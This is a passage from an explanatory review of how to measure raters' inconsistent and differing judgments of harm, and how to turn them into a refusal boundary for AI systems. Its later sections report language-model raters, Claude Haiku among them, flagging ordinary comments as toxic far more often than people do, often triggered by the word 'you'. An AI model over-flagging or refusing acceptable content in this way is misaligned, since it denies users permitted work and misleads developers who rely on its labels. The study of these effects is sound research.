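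About 40 repeats, each from a different rater, are enough to distinguish 72% from 50% with 80% power. The repeated cases must be near the midpoint, because nearly everyone objects both times to a case at severity 9. Rewording the repeated case keeps raters from recalling their first answer, but it may slightly change the case's severity, which would make raters look less decided than they are.

### What repeated judgments show

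Abercrombie and colleagues found that people's first and second labels for offensive texts matched 74.4% of the time. If those texts lay at the group's midpoint, which nobody measured, this match rate implies an r of about 0.7. Roughly 70% of the variation would then come from lasting features of the person or the text, and 30% from the rater's wavering.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Each of two batches included 40 unannounced repeats. One researcher gave the same label to 76% of the repeats and the other to 84%. The two agreed with each other on 74% of items, so at first glance they disagreed with each other hardly more than with themselves.

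Most uses annoyed neither annotator, however, and agreement on those hides their disagreement about the rest. One annotator found 91 uses annoying and the other 66. If the two had ranked the uses alike and differed only in strictness, nearly all of those 66 would have annoyed the first annotator too, but only 19 (29%) did. Wavering also reduces this overlap, but each annotator agreed with themselves about annoying uses far more than with the other. People can therefore differ in how they rank cases, which a model with one threshold per rater leaves out. Such differences may be larger for irritation at a phrase than for judgments of harm.

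Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of ratings of AI conversations and requests. PRISM records people's scores for language models' answers. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 were.

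The PluriHarms figure is a poor measure of wavering because nobody in that study rated the same request twice. The figure comes from seven pairs of different requests on similar subjects, and in four of those pairs one request is more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

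Some answers may express no opinion at all. One PRISM participant rated a model's reply to a plain "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and averaging them doesn't help because there is no underlying view to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, but they had selected those cases because one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by 15 points or more. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

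Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that unstable answers bias the results towards permissiveness.

The response curve suggests another explanation. Suppose two raters have the same spread of 1, but one has a threshold of 5 and the other a threshold of 7. At severity 7, the stricter rater objects 97.7% of the time and contradicts themselves on only 4% of repeats. The more tolerant rater objects half the time and contradicts themselves on half of repeats. If most of the compared requests were fairly severe, as the reactor requests are, strict raters would look more consistent without being any more careful. Filtering by consistency would then remove tolerant people's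 views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the models trained on the data.

### A fuller list of sources

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* provides names for the parts that these studies mix together. In its framework, the answer of rater i to case j on occasion n depends on

f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijn)

where

- μ_j is the interpretation of the case that people share,
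- δ_ij is the way this rater's lasting interpretation of this case departs from the shared one,
- β_j is the ambiguity or difficulty of the case for everyone,
- ρ_i is a lasting tendency of the rater, such as strictness,
- σ_ijn is momentary variation, from tiredness or distraction for example.

The term δ_ij allows two equally strict raters to object to different cases, as the two annotators of "rather than" did. Both δ_ij and σ_ijn concern one rater and one case, so only repeated judgments can separate them.

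The researchers applied the framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had each decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Some judges accepted explanations much more readily than others did, and the variance between judges was 1.16. The variance between items was 0.94. Particular combinations of writer and judge contributed another 0.23, and the writer alone contributed only 0.02.

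These numbers fit the view that annotators have lasting standards, but four people are too few to show how much people in general differ. The model's logistic form also fixes the residual variance at 3.29, which is more than the four components' combined 2.35. This residual mixes momentary variation with individual interpretations, because each annotator judged each explanation only once.

### The many-facet Rasch model

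In most labelling projects each person judges only a few of the cases. A strict rater may happen to receive mild cases and look tolerant, and a case may look severe because strict raters judged it. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre developed in the 1980s from Georg Rasch's work on tests, deals with this by estimating cases and raters together. For ratings with several ordered answers, it is

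log(P_k/P_(k−1)) = x − d − a − c_k

Here P_k is the probability that the rater chooses answer k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. The variable x is the severity of the case, and a is the rater's threshold relative to the average rater's, which is low for a strict rater. The cut-point c_k measures how hard it is to move from answer k − 1 to answer k. If raters answer several questions about each case, d is the difficulty of the question. For example, asking whether a comment calls for genocide sets a higher bar than asking whether it is disrespectful.

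Suppose raters can call a case acceptable, doubtful or unacceptable, with cut-points at −1 and +1. The case has a severity of 1 and the question has a difficulty of 0.

| Rater | a | Acceptable | Doubtful | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Average | 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Tolerant | +1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

For the average rater, the log-ratio of doubtful to acceptable is 1 + 1 = 2, so "doubtful" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "acceptable". The log-ratio of unacceptable to doubtful is 1 − 1 = 0, so those two are equally likely. An average of raw answers would vary with which raters judged the case. The model attributes that variation to the raters and leaves the case's severity at 1.

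With a single yes-or-no question, the formula gives an S-shaped curve almost identical to the bell-curve version with a spread of about 1.7 units. That spread is the same for every rater. The model has no parameter for how much each rater wavers, so a rater who wavers more than others shows up only as someone whose answers fit the model badly.

### From hate speech to model raters

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used the model to place 50,070 social media comments on a scale from supportive to genocidal. They recruited 11,143 people, each of whom answered ten questions about 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each reviewed by about four people. The other six came from a small reference set that spanned the scale. These shared comments allow the model to compare two raters who have no ordinary comment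 in common. The design also ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

The estimates of raters' thresholds had a reliability of 94%, which means estimation error accounted for only about 6% of the variation among them. This is strong evidence that raters differ from one another in strictness within a session. It is weaker evidence of lasting differences, because raters took part for a median of 49 minutes and the model would count a bad mood as strictness. The ten answers about a comment also overlap (those on violence and genocide correlated at 0.93), but the model treats them as separate evidence, which probably makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

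Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters do not need to agree. Two people with very different thresholds should rate the same comment differently. But each person must apply their own standard consistently for the model to summarize it with one number. They used fit statistics, among other checks, to remove raters who seemed to give poor labels. However, someone who consistently orders comments differently from the majority can fit the model as badly as someone who clicks at random, so checking fit may remove both.

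Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed language models on this human scale. They fixed the severities of the comments and the difficulties of the questions at the values estimated from people's answers, then estimated a threshold for each of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They call this threshold the rater's "severity", so a rater with low severity is strict. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less strict, with a correlation of 0.52.

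A single threshold per model misses much of the variation in how strictly it judges comments. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their general strictness predicted, but they were mostly less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Every model was stricter than expected about comments that target Muslims. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group, the model's threshold for that group differed significantly from its general threshold. Reversing the order of the questions also made the four least capable models significantly less likely to flag comments.

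Agreement between the models did not reveal these problems. Their answers on violence agreed fairly well (0.758, where 1 is perfect), even though the cut-points for that question came out in the wrong order. Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one answer per comment from each model, so their results show how models differ from people, but not how often a model would change its own answer.

### When raters do not share one scale

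The Rasch model assumes that everyone orders cases along the same scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, object that models of this family treat real differences in perception as errors of fit. They propose instead to measure how well a rater's scores respond to severity, without assuming a common scale. This requires only a yes-or-no reference for each case, which can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from other members of the crowd.

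Responsiveness in their sense has two parts. One is that each higher score should mean a greater chance that the case is a violation. Write p(s) for the share of violations among the cases to which a rater gives score s. The measure for this part, the monotonic precision area, is

(1/M) · Σ_s Σ_(i<s) [p(s) − max_(j≤i) p(j)]

The measure compares the share of violations at every pair of scores. It adds up the rises from the lower score to the higher, subtracts any falls, and divides by the largest possible total, M, which is 6 on a five-point scale. If one rater's shares of violations at scores 0 to 4 are 5%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 90%, the measure is 0.73. For another rater with shares of 5%, 40%, 38%, 41% and 90%, it is 0.56, because the shares at scores 1, 2 and 3 are nearly equal.

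The other part is the ability to tell violations from safe cases:

Σ_s P(score below s | safe) · P(score of s | violation)

This is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. The second rater could do well on this measure despite making no useful distinctions in the middle of the scale.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues applied both measures to groups of raters, defined by ethnicity, age and gender, who had scored AI-generated images for harm. When the reference came from guideline-trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest results for graded severity, but they separated violations from safe images about as well as the other groups did. When the reference came from the rest of the crowd, Black groups had the lowest results on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgment may miss harms that historically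 marginalized groups perceive and the guidelines cover.

A developer who kept only the most "responsive" raters would therefore exclude different people depending on the reference. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. Unless raters judge the same items more than once, a low result might reflect a different view of severity, an unusual use of the scale, or inconsistency.

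The DICES dataset makes group differences easier to detect by collecting many more answers per case. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 123 people judge the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations in one part of the dataset, and 60 to 70 people judge each of the 990 conversations in the other. With 123 answers, the share of people who object has a standard error of at most 4.5 percentage points, so an even split is unlikely to result from who happened to take part.

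A later study of psychiatrists reports that demographic factors in DICES systematically predicted disagreement between raters. Wavering alone would not produce this pattern, because random changes of mind do not correlate with age or ethnicity. Demographic factors may still predict an individual's judgments poorly, as they did in PluriHarms.

### Three psychiatrists and a rubric

That later study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), tested whether experts agree with each other more than members of the public do. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They first practised together for 90 minutes, and used a detailed rubric with eight criteria on five-point scales.

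The raters' intraclass correlation, the share of variation in single ratings that reflects differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement. Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder. The largest and smallest levels of disagreement differed by only about 0.14 of a point, but for suicide the difference was too large to be due to chance.

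The raters' average scores differed consistently, at 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, and interviews helped to explain why. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another considered whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third emphasized cultural context. The raters differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states an AI's limits. Rater C gave a high grade only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

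Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is irreducible, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Rater C gave 92% of all responses a 2 on boundaries, so it is unsurprising that 96% of the responses A scored 4 got a 2 from C. The two raters applied different rules to a criterion that allowed both. A rubric that stated whether the reminder must be explicit would probably bring their scores closer, even if they still disagreed about what an AI should do. The interviews show a real difference in values, but the size of the gap in scores depends partly on how the researchers wrote the question.

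The harm ratings are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but later take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more harm than the others did. If 5 means best, C saw the least harm and was not consistently strict. Wavering cannot explain the steady gaps between the psychiatrists' averages, but they rated each response only once, so the study does not show how much of their remaining disagreement comes from wavering.

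### Treating disagreement as error

Many projects treat any departure from the group's answer as a mistake. The simplest method is to give each case the label that most raters chose. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced a more careful one, which estimates how reliable each rater is. It assumes that each case has a true class, here acceptable or unacceptable, and that each rater has a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, as in signal detection theory:

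1. It starts by taking the share of objections to each case as the probability that the case is truly unacceptable.
2. It estimates each rater's H and F by comparing their answers with these probabilities.
3. It recalculates the probability for each case, giving more weight to raters who separate the classes well.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, each objection multiplies the odds that the case is unacceptable by H/F, and each acceptance multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). Suppose the odds start even, one reliable rater (H = 90%, F = 10%) objects, and two unreliable raters (H = 60%, F = 40%) accept. The odds become 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or an 80% probability that the case is unacceptable, whereas a majority vote would have made it acceptable.

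The best argument for this approach is that many differences are mistakes. The annotators of "rather than" changed 16% to 24% of their own labels on hidden repeats. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators described what potentially toxic comments implied, then reviewed their disagreements. Depending on the question, they attributed differences on 2% to 21% of comments to errors alone. Averaging or weighting reduces the effect of such errors, while preserving every answer as a viewpoint would preserve the errors too. If raters are applying a written policy, their answers can also be wrong under that policy.

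Dawid and Skene's method fails when raters have different thresholds and there is no policy for deciding whose is right. Suppose seven of ten raters have a threshold of 7, three have a threshold of 5, and all ten are perfectly consistent. At severity 6, the three object to every case and the seven accept every case. The method will usually label these cases acceptable and estimate that the three raters often give false alarms. More cases of the same kind only make these estimates more certain, although nothing in the data shows that the three are mistaken.

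### Treating disagreement as information

One reason to preserve disagreement is that, without an outside standard, calling a stable minority wrong means deciding whose view counts, and the calculation hides that decision. Another is that a majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people object, although a cautious developer would treat the two cases differently.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. This fits the concern that training towards a single best answer hides disagreement. But the study did not test this directly by comparing training on majority labels with training on every rater's answer.

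The second look at ToxiREX gives more direct support. Depending on the question, the three annotators had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. For most questions, differences that the annotators themselves considered defensible made up the largest share of the remaining disagreement. However, the sample was only 47 of the 499 English comments, and Schouten and colleagues had restricted it to comments whose toxicity the annotators already agreed on. The results therefore show more about how people interpret a comment than about where they draw the line.

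If a minority's objections are mistakes, most of them should disappear when the same people judge the cases again. If they reflect a lower threshold, they should return, and the same people should object to other cases of similar severity. On the evidence so far, a substantial part of disagreement is wavering or error, and another substantial part is stable. The size of each part varies with the task, so a developer has to measure it instead of assuming either explanation in advance.

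A persistent difference between raters needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a difference in values. A rater who has misread a question will misread it again, so repeating the question alone won't reveal the mistake. Interviews can reveal it, as they did with the psychiatrists' criterion for boundaries. If two raters still give opposite answers after the researcher has made the instructions explicit, they more probably disagree about what is acceptable.

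Researchers can collect this evidence with only nine judgments per rater. If 200 raters each judge six shared reference cases and three hidden repeats, the project gains 600 repeats and a common basis for comparing strictness. Researchers can then estimate wavering and strictness separately, and find the cases that particular raters judge in their own way.

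## Setting one boundary from many raters

To decide where the system should stop, a developer needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is and whose objections count, as well as how much each rater's judgments vary and how far apart the raters' thresholds are.

### The cost rule

Suppose a system has to decide whether to carry out a request. Let p be the probability that the action is unacceptable, h the cost of carrying out an unacceptable action, and r the cost of refraining from an acceptable one. Acting costs p·h on average, and refraining costs (1 − p)·r. Acting is cheaper when p·h is less than (1 − p)·r, which rearranges to

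p < r/(r + h)

If h is nine times r, the system should act only when the probability that the action is unacceptable is below 10%. On a response curve with a midpoint of 6 and a spread of 1, that limit puts the boundary at 4.7. If h is 99 times r, the limit is 1% and the boundary is 3.7. The midpoint is the right boundary only if a wrong action and a wrong refusal are equally bad.

The rule needs only the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error, but that ratio differs between actions. A user can delete a bad email draft but can't recall an email the assistant has sent, so the same response curve can justify a higher boundary for drafting than for sending. The two harms may also fall on different people. Refusing to answer a question about locks harms a user who is locked out of their shed, while answering it may harm a householder who never used the system.

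### What the probability means when people disagree

For an assistant with a single user, p is the chance that this user would object on this occasion. If the system must follow a written policy, p is the chance that the policy forbids the action. When many people sincerely disagree and no policy decides between them, the action isn't simply acceptable or unacceptable, so the most natural reading of p is the chance that a randomly chosen person objects, which equals the share who object.

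On this reading, the cost rule adds up costs across the population, so using it involves a value judgment as well as a measurement. Suppose 10% of answers to a case are objections, either because everyone objects one time in ten or because the same tenth of the population always objects. The rule sets the same boundary in both situations, although in the second the unwanted actions always fall on the same people. A developer who thinks that is unfair needs a different rule, and collecting more judgments will not show whether it is unfair.

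The rule also counts every objection equally, whether it expresses mild distaste or fear of serious injury. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a related problem in training language models on people's choices between responses. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by 1 unit and 30% prefer response B by 10 units. On average, people are better off with B by 2.3 units. In the standard model of noisy choices, a stronger preference makes a person's choices more predictable, but they still get only one vote per question. A therefore wins 51% of the time, and the usual training method gives it the higher score.

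Their alternative method reduced disagreement with a simulated population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It is guaranteed to work only if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In the example above they aren't, and the method would also choose A. To account for intensity, a developer has to ask about it or give different people's objections different weights.

### Comparing the rules

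Suppose nine people in ten resemble the example rater, with a threshold of 6 and a spread of 1. The others belong to a group that suffers most of the harm from the actions in question. Their threshold is 4, with the same spread.

| Rule | Boundary | Share of everyone who objects there | Share of the affected group who object there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population midpoint | 5.87 | 50% | 97% |
| At most 10% of everyone objects | 4.28 | 10% | 61% |
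| At most 10% of the affected group objects | 2.72 | 1% | 10% |
| A personal line for each user, at 10% | 4.72 for most, 2.72 for the affected group | 10% | 10% |

A majority vote by a very large panel gives the same boundary as the midpoint. Nearly everyone in the affected group objects at that boundary, but the result of the vote doesn't show this. Even limiting objections to a tenth of the population allows actions that most of the affected group rejects. If an objection from that group is given three times the weight of one from anybody else, the cost rule moves the boundary from 4.28 to 3.57.

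To protect the affected group directly, the developer has to refuse requests between 2.72 and 4.72, which at least nine in ten of the other users would accept. The developer also has to identify the group and measure its views. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, a panel of 123 people would include about 12 of its members, so its objection rate for a single case could have a standard error of 14 percentage points. If the developer compares many groups and follows the strictest, some of that group's apparent strictness will be due to chance.

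### A line for each user

In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) built a filter for hateful comments that learns each user's limits. A new user starts with the population's median thresholds on ten dimensions, such as insult and violence. The filter adjusts these thresholds as the user flags comments or leaves them unflagged, and uses only the personal thresholds after 100 ratings. Its accuracy was up to 32% higher than that of filters that are the same for everyone.

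A weakness of the published update rule is that it can lower thresholds unrelated to the user's objection. When a user flags a comment, the filter lowers every threshold that the comment scored below. Suppose a new user has an insult threshold of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags a violent comment that contains no insult. The user's insult threshold still falls to about 0.42.

How soon a system should rely on a user's own answers depends on how much people differ. If thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.8 and each person's judgments vary with a spread of 0.6, five well-placed answers justify giving the user's data about 85% of the weight. Gajewska and colleagues' slower schedule may suit their filter, which must learn ten thresholds from comments that nobody chose for the purpose.

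A personal line makes sense when the harm falls on the user, as it does with offensive comments. It makes less sense for lock-picking instructions, because a tolerant user can't accept the risk of burglary on someone else's behalf. For such requests, a developer can set a common line and let users choose only stricter ones. Even where personal lines are appropriate, predictions of individual judgments remain rough, with an average error of about 20 points in PluriHarms.

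### What small panels do

Many labelling projects ask three people about each case and keep the majority's answer. If 40% of people object to a case, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters object is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

The panel therefore disagrees with the majority of the population about a third of the time. This falls to 32% with five raters, 15% with 25, and 2% with about 100.

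Small panels also distort low objection rates. If 20% of people object to a case, a majority of three flags it only 10% of the time. A developer who fits a curve to majority labels and reads off the 10% point therefore gets a boundary of about 5.1 in the running example, where 20% of people object. The error is in the same direction as slope bias. Fitting the curve to individual votes avoids this error.

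The treatment of ties also affects where the boundary falls. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments, most of them with four raters. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. Because a two-two tie counts as toxic, a fixed panel of four would label a comment toxic 52% of the time if 40% of people object to it. The actual rate would differ, since the project seems to have added raters when the first four disagreed.

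Yue and Vance also estimated what infinitely many raters would decide, which they call the noise-free majority. They assume that each comment has some unknown share of potential raters who would call it toxic, and that the people who actually rated it are a random sample of those potential raters. They then find the distribution of these shares that makes all the observed votes most probable. A comment is toxic under the noise-free majority if its share is at least one half.

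The study used these labels to estimate how much more often toxic comments receive toxic replies than other comments do. The ratio depends heavily on how many raters contributed to each label.

| Raters behind each label | Toxic replies to toxic comments, relative to other comments |
|---|---|
| One | 1.63 times as common |
| Three | 2.10 times |
| All available | 2.39 times |
| Infinitely many (estimated) | 2.82 times |

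Noisy labels hide part of the pattern because they put some toxic comments in the non-toxic group and some non-toxic comments in the toxic group. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.42 to 3.25. The model also fits some of the data badly. It predicted that 21% of comments with five or six raters would have exactly one toxic vote, but 70% did.

The noise-free majority is still a majority vote, so it calls a comment acceptable even if 45% of people object to it.

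### Clearer definitions and model raters

Some disagreement disappears when the question is clearer. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaces short definitions of harmful content with long documents called constitutions, each covering a single category. They include required elements, worked examples and rulings on edge cases, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, another AI system looks for the ambiguous passage in the constitution and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

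Three people and three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) then applied the same constitutions to 392 test conversations, judging whether the user intended harm. Berlin and Swanda counted how often each trio was not unanimous.

| Category | People, per 1,000 conversations | Models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
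| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The large gap for non-violent crime is about 118 conversations against 33. For harassment it is only 17 against 15, which could easily be chance. The human annotators also disagreed partly because they often assigned a conversation to one category and then didn't consider whether it belonged in others too. Better instructions might correct this misunderstanding.

The constitutions also made models agree more on real ChatGPT conversations. Disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 about intent to harass fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. Some of this drop may be due to a narrower definition of the category. The constitution excludes, for example, fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI, which leaves fewer conversations to disagree about.

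Most of the remaining disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked were ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could decide between them only by assuming how suspicious to be of the user. That assumption resembles the choice between h and r in the cost rule. If a constitution didn't specify how bad each error is relative to the other, each model would apply its own weighting.

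### Whether consistency brings the line closer to people's own

A definition can make raters agree on a line that few people share. Suppose a policy forbids everything above severity 7 and three models apply it perfectly. The models agree on every case, but the example rater objects to 84% of cases at severity 7, which the policy allows. Berlin and Swanda intend their definitions to be prescriptive, meaning that raters apply the policy instead of their own views. Their results therefore show that models follow a document more uniformly than people do, but not that the document matches what people accept.

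Yue and Vance's study shows that a model can be consistent and still be mistaken. When Claude Haiku 5.5 relabelled a sample of the comments, only 2.4% of its flags changed. But it called 22% of all comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a sample toxic. Much of the excess came from comments that address someone as "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or "your" and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

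To test whether the word "you" itself made Haiku flag replies as toxic, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in replies that few or no raters had found toxic. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so toxicity appeared to rise with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly in the crowd's labels. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made this distortion larger.

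Overall agreement with people did not reveal the false rise in Haiku's labels. The open model Gemma 3 showed no such rise, yet it agreed with the crowd less than Haiku did when each model flagged as many comments as the crowd (0.26 against 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A developer should therefore compare a model with people separately for each kind of case that matters. Yue and Vance's remedy is to correct the model's predictions using human labels for a sample chosen with known probabilities. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

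A model's uncertainty only partly shows which of its labels people should check. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on four datasets of online comments. The models were less certain about comments on which people disagreed, which would help a developer decide which cases to send to human reviewers. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they gave labels that none of the human raters had chosen. Three of the datasets had only about six raters per comment, so another person might have chosen some of those labels.

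Definitions bring labels closer to people's own line when the original question misled them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the 350 DICES conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules to predict which conversations that person would call unsafe. A rule might combine a false claim by the user with a friendly change of subject by the chatbot. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

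Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Clearer instructions could correct that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful statement, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about one. The experts accepted these responses. A clearer policy would make the labels agree, but its author would have to decide whether changing the subject is good enough, and people who disagreed with that decision would still object to the system's behaviour.

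Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority view within each demographic group. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that an objection shared within any group counts. Since the added rules can only flag more conversations as unsafe, every group's mistakes would count too. If five groups each independently flagged 5% of acceptable conversations by mistake, the combined rules would flag 23% of them. The researchers tested their method mostly on labels from language models, so the rules it finds for people need checking with those people.

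### Margins and questions

After choosing a rule, a developer still has only an estimate of the boundary. Suppose the estimated point at which 10% of people object is 4.72, with a standard error of 0.17. To be about 95% sure that no more than 10% object, the developer can subtract 1.645 × 0.17 and set the boundary at 4.44. If the original estimate was right, only 6% of people object at 4.44.

The cost rule alone justifies a much smaller margin. When the estimate of the threshold a has a standard error e, the chance of an objection becomes

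P(objection at x) = Φ((x − a)/√(s² + e²))

With s = 1 and e = 0.17, this lowers the 10% point only from 4.72 to 4.70. The larger margin adds caution against setting the boundary too high, so a developer who has already allowed for that in h would be counting it twice.

A margin protects against random error but may be too small to offset bias. In an earlier example, slope bias raised the 10% boundary to 5.07, and subtracting a margin of 0.28 would still leave it too high.

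Cautious labelling can also create a safety margin. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) had evaluators mark a whole stretch of a simulated agent's behaviour as unsafe if any moment in it was. Harmless moments that usually occurred in such stretches also counted as unsafe. With enough correctly labelled data, the method can overestimate the danger of the agent's behaviour but not underestimate it.

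A system can also ask before acting. If a question costs k and always gets a correct answer, asking is the cheapest option when k is less than both p·h and (1 − p)·r. The system should therefore ask when

k/h < p < 1 − k/r

With r = 1, h = 9 and k = 0.3, the limits are 3.3% and 70%. In the running example, the system acts below severity 4.2, asks between 4.2 and 6.5, and refrains above 6.5. If k, the penalty for asking, is more than 0.9, asking is never worthwhile and the system goes back to the single boundary at 4.7.

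A question should go to someone whose answer can settle it. A user can say whether the assistant should send an email in their name, but their claim to own a lock doesn't settle whether the assistant should help open it, because a burglar would say the same. For requests that could harm others, it may be better to ask a human reviewer, though this costs more. Asking more questions may also make the answers less reliable, because people who are asked too often may approve requests without reading them.

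### Conformal prediction

The margins above depend on having the right response curve. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits with a guaranteed error rate, does not. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) applied it to flying robots in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches the robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The method then uses the N states at which the person stopped it:

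1. For each of these states, it measures the distance to the nearest of the others.
2. It sorts the N distances from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the k-th distance as the limit, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the miss rate the developer will tolerate.
4. In use, it gives a warning whenever the robot comes within that distance of any recorded unsafe state.

On average, the system then misses at most a fraction ε of unsafe runs, because a new unsafe state from the same source is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. This guarantee holds even if distance is a poor measure of danger.

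The same idea is simpler on a severity scale. Suppose a developer collects 99 cases to which randomly chosen people objected, and wants to miss at most 10% of future ones. Then k is 90, so the boundary is the 90th highest severity, or the tenth lowest. The system refuses everything at or above it.

The tolerated miss rate must be at least 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of unsafe examples. With 25 examples the minimum is 3.8%, and a 1% rate requires 99. The guarantee is also an average over many possible datasets. If the tolerated rate is 10%, a boundary set from one collection of 99 unsafe examples would usually have a true miss rate between about 7% and 13%.

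This miss rate is the share of objectionable cases that the system allows, whereas the cost rule uses the probability that a given case is objectionable. The overall frequency of objectionable cases links the two. If 2% of requests are objectionable and the system misses 10% of those, then 0.2% of all requests are both objectionable and allowed. That average can be low even if the cases just below the boundary are much more likely to be objectionable than the cost rule permits.

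Feldman and colleagues assume that the unsafe examples are independent, that they come from the same robot policy in the same conditions as future ones, and that what counts as unsafe stays fixed. Judgments of acceptability can break each of these assumptions. A staircase selects cases that differ from those in actual use, a rater's threshold may shift with the mix of cases, and a new version of an assistant may be objectionable in new ways. The developer therefore needs a random sample of objectionable cases from actual use, and a new sample after any large change.

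The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. In one simulation, the robot hit an obstacle in 52% of its original runs. A system with a tolerated miss rate of 20% prevented every collision in 50 test runs, but it gave frequent warnings. Using recorded safe states as well as unsafe ones reduced the false alarms. A boundary at the bottom of the severity scale would refuse everything and so meet any target for missed cases, so a developer also has to measure how often the system refuses cases that people accept.
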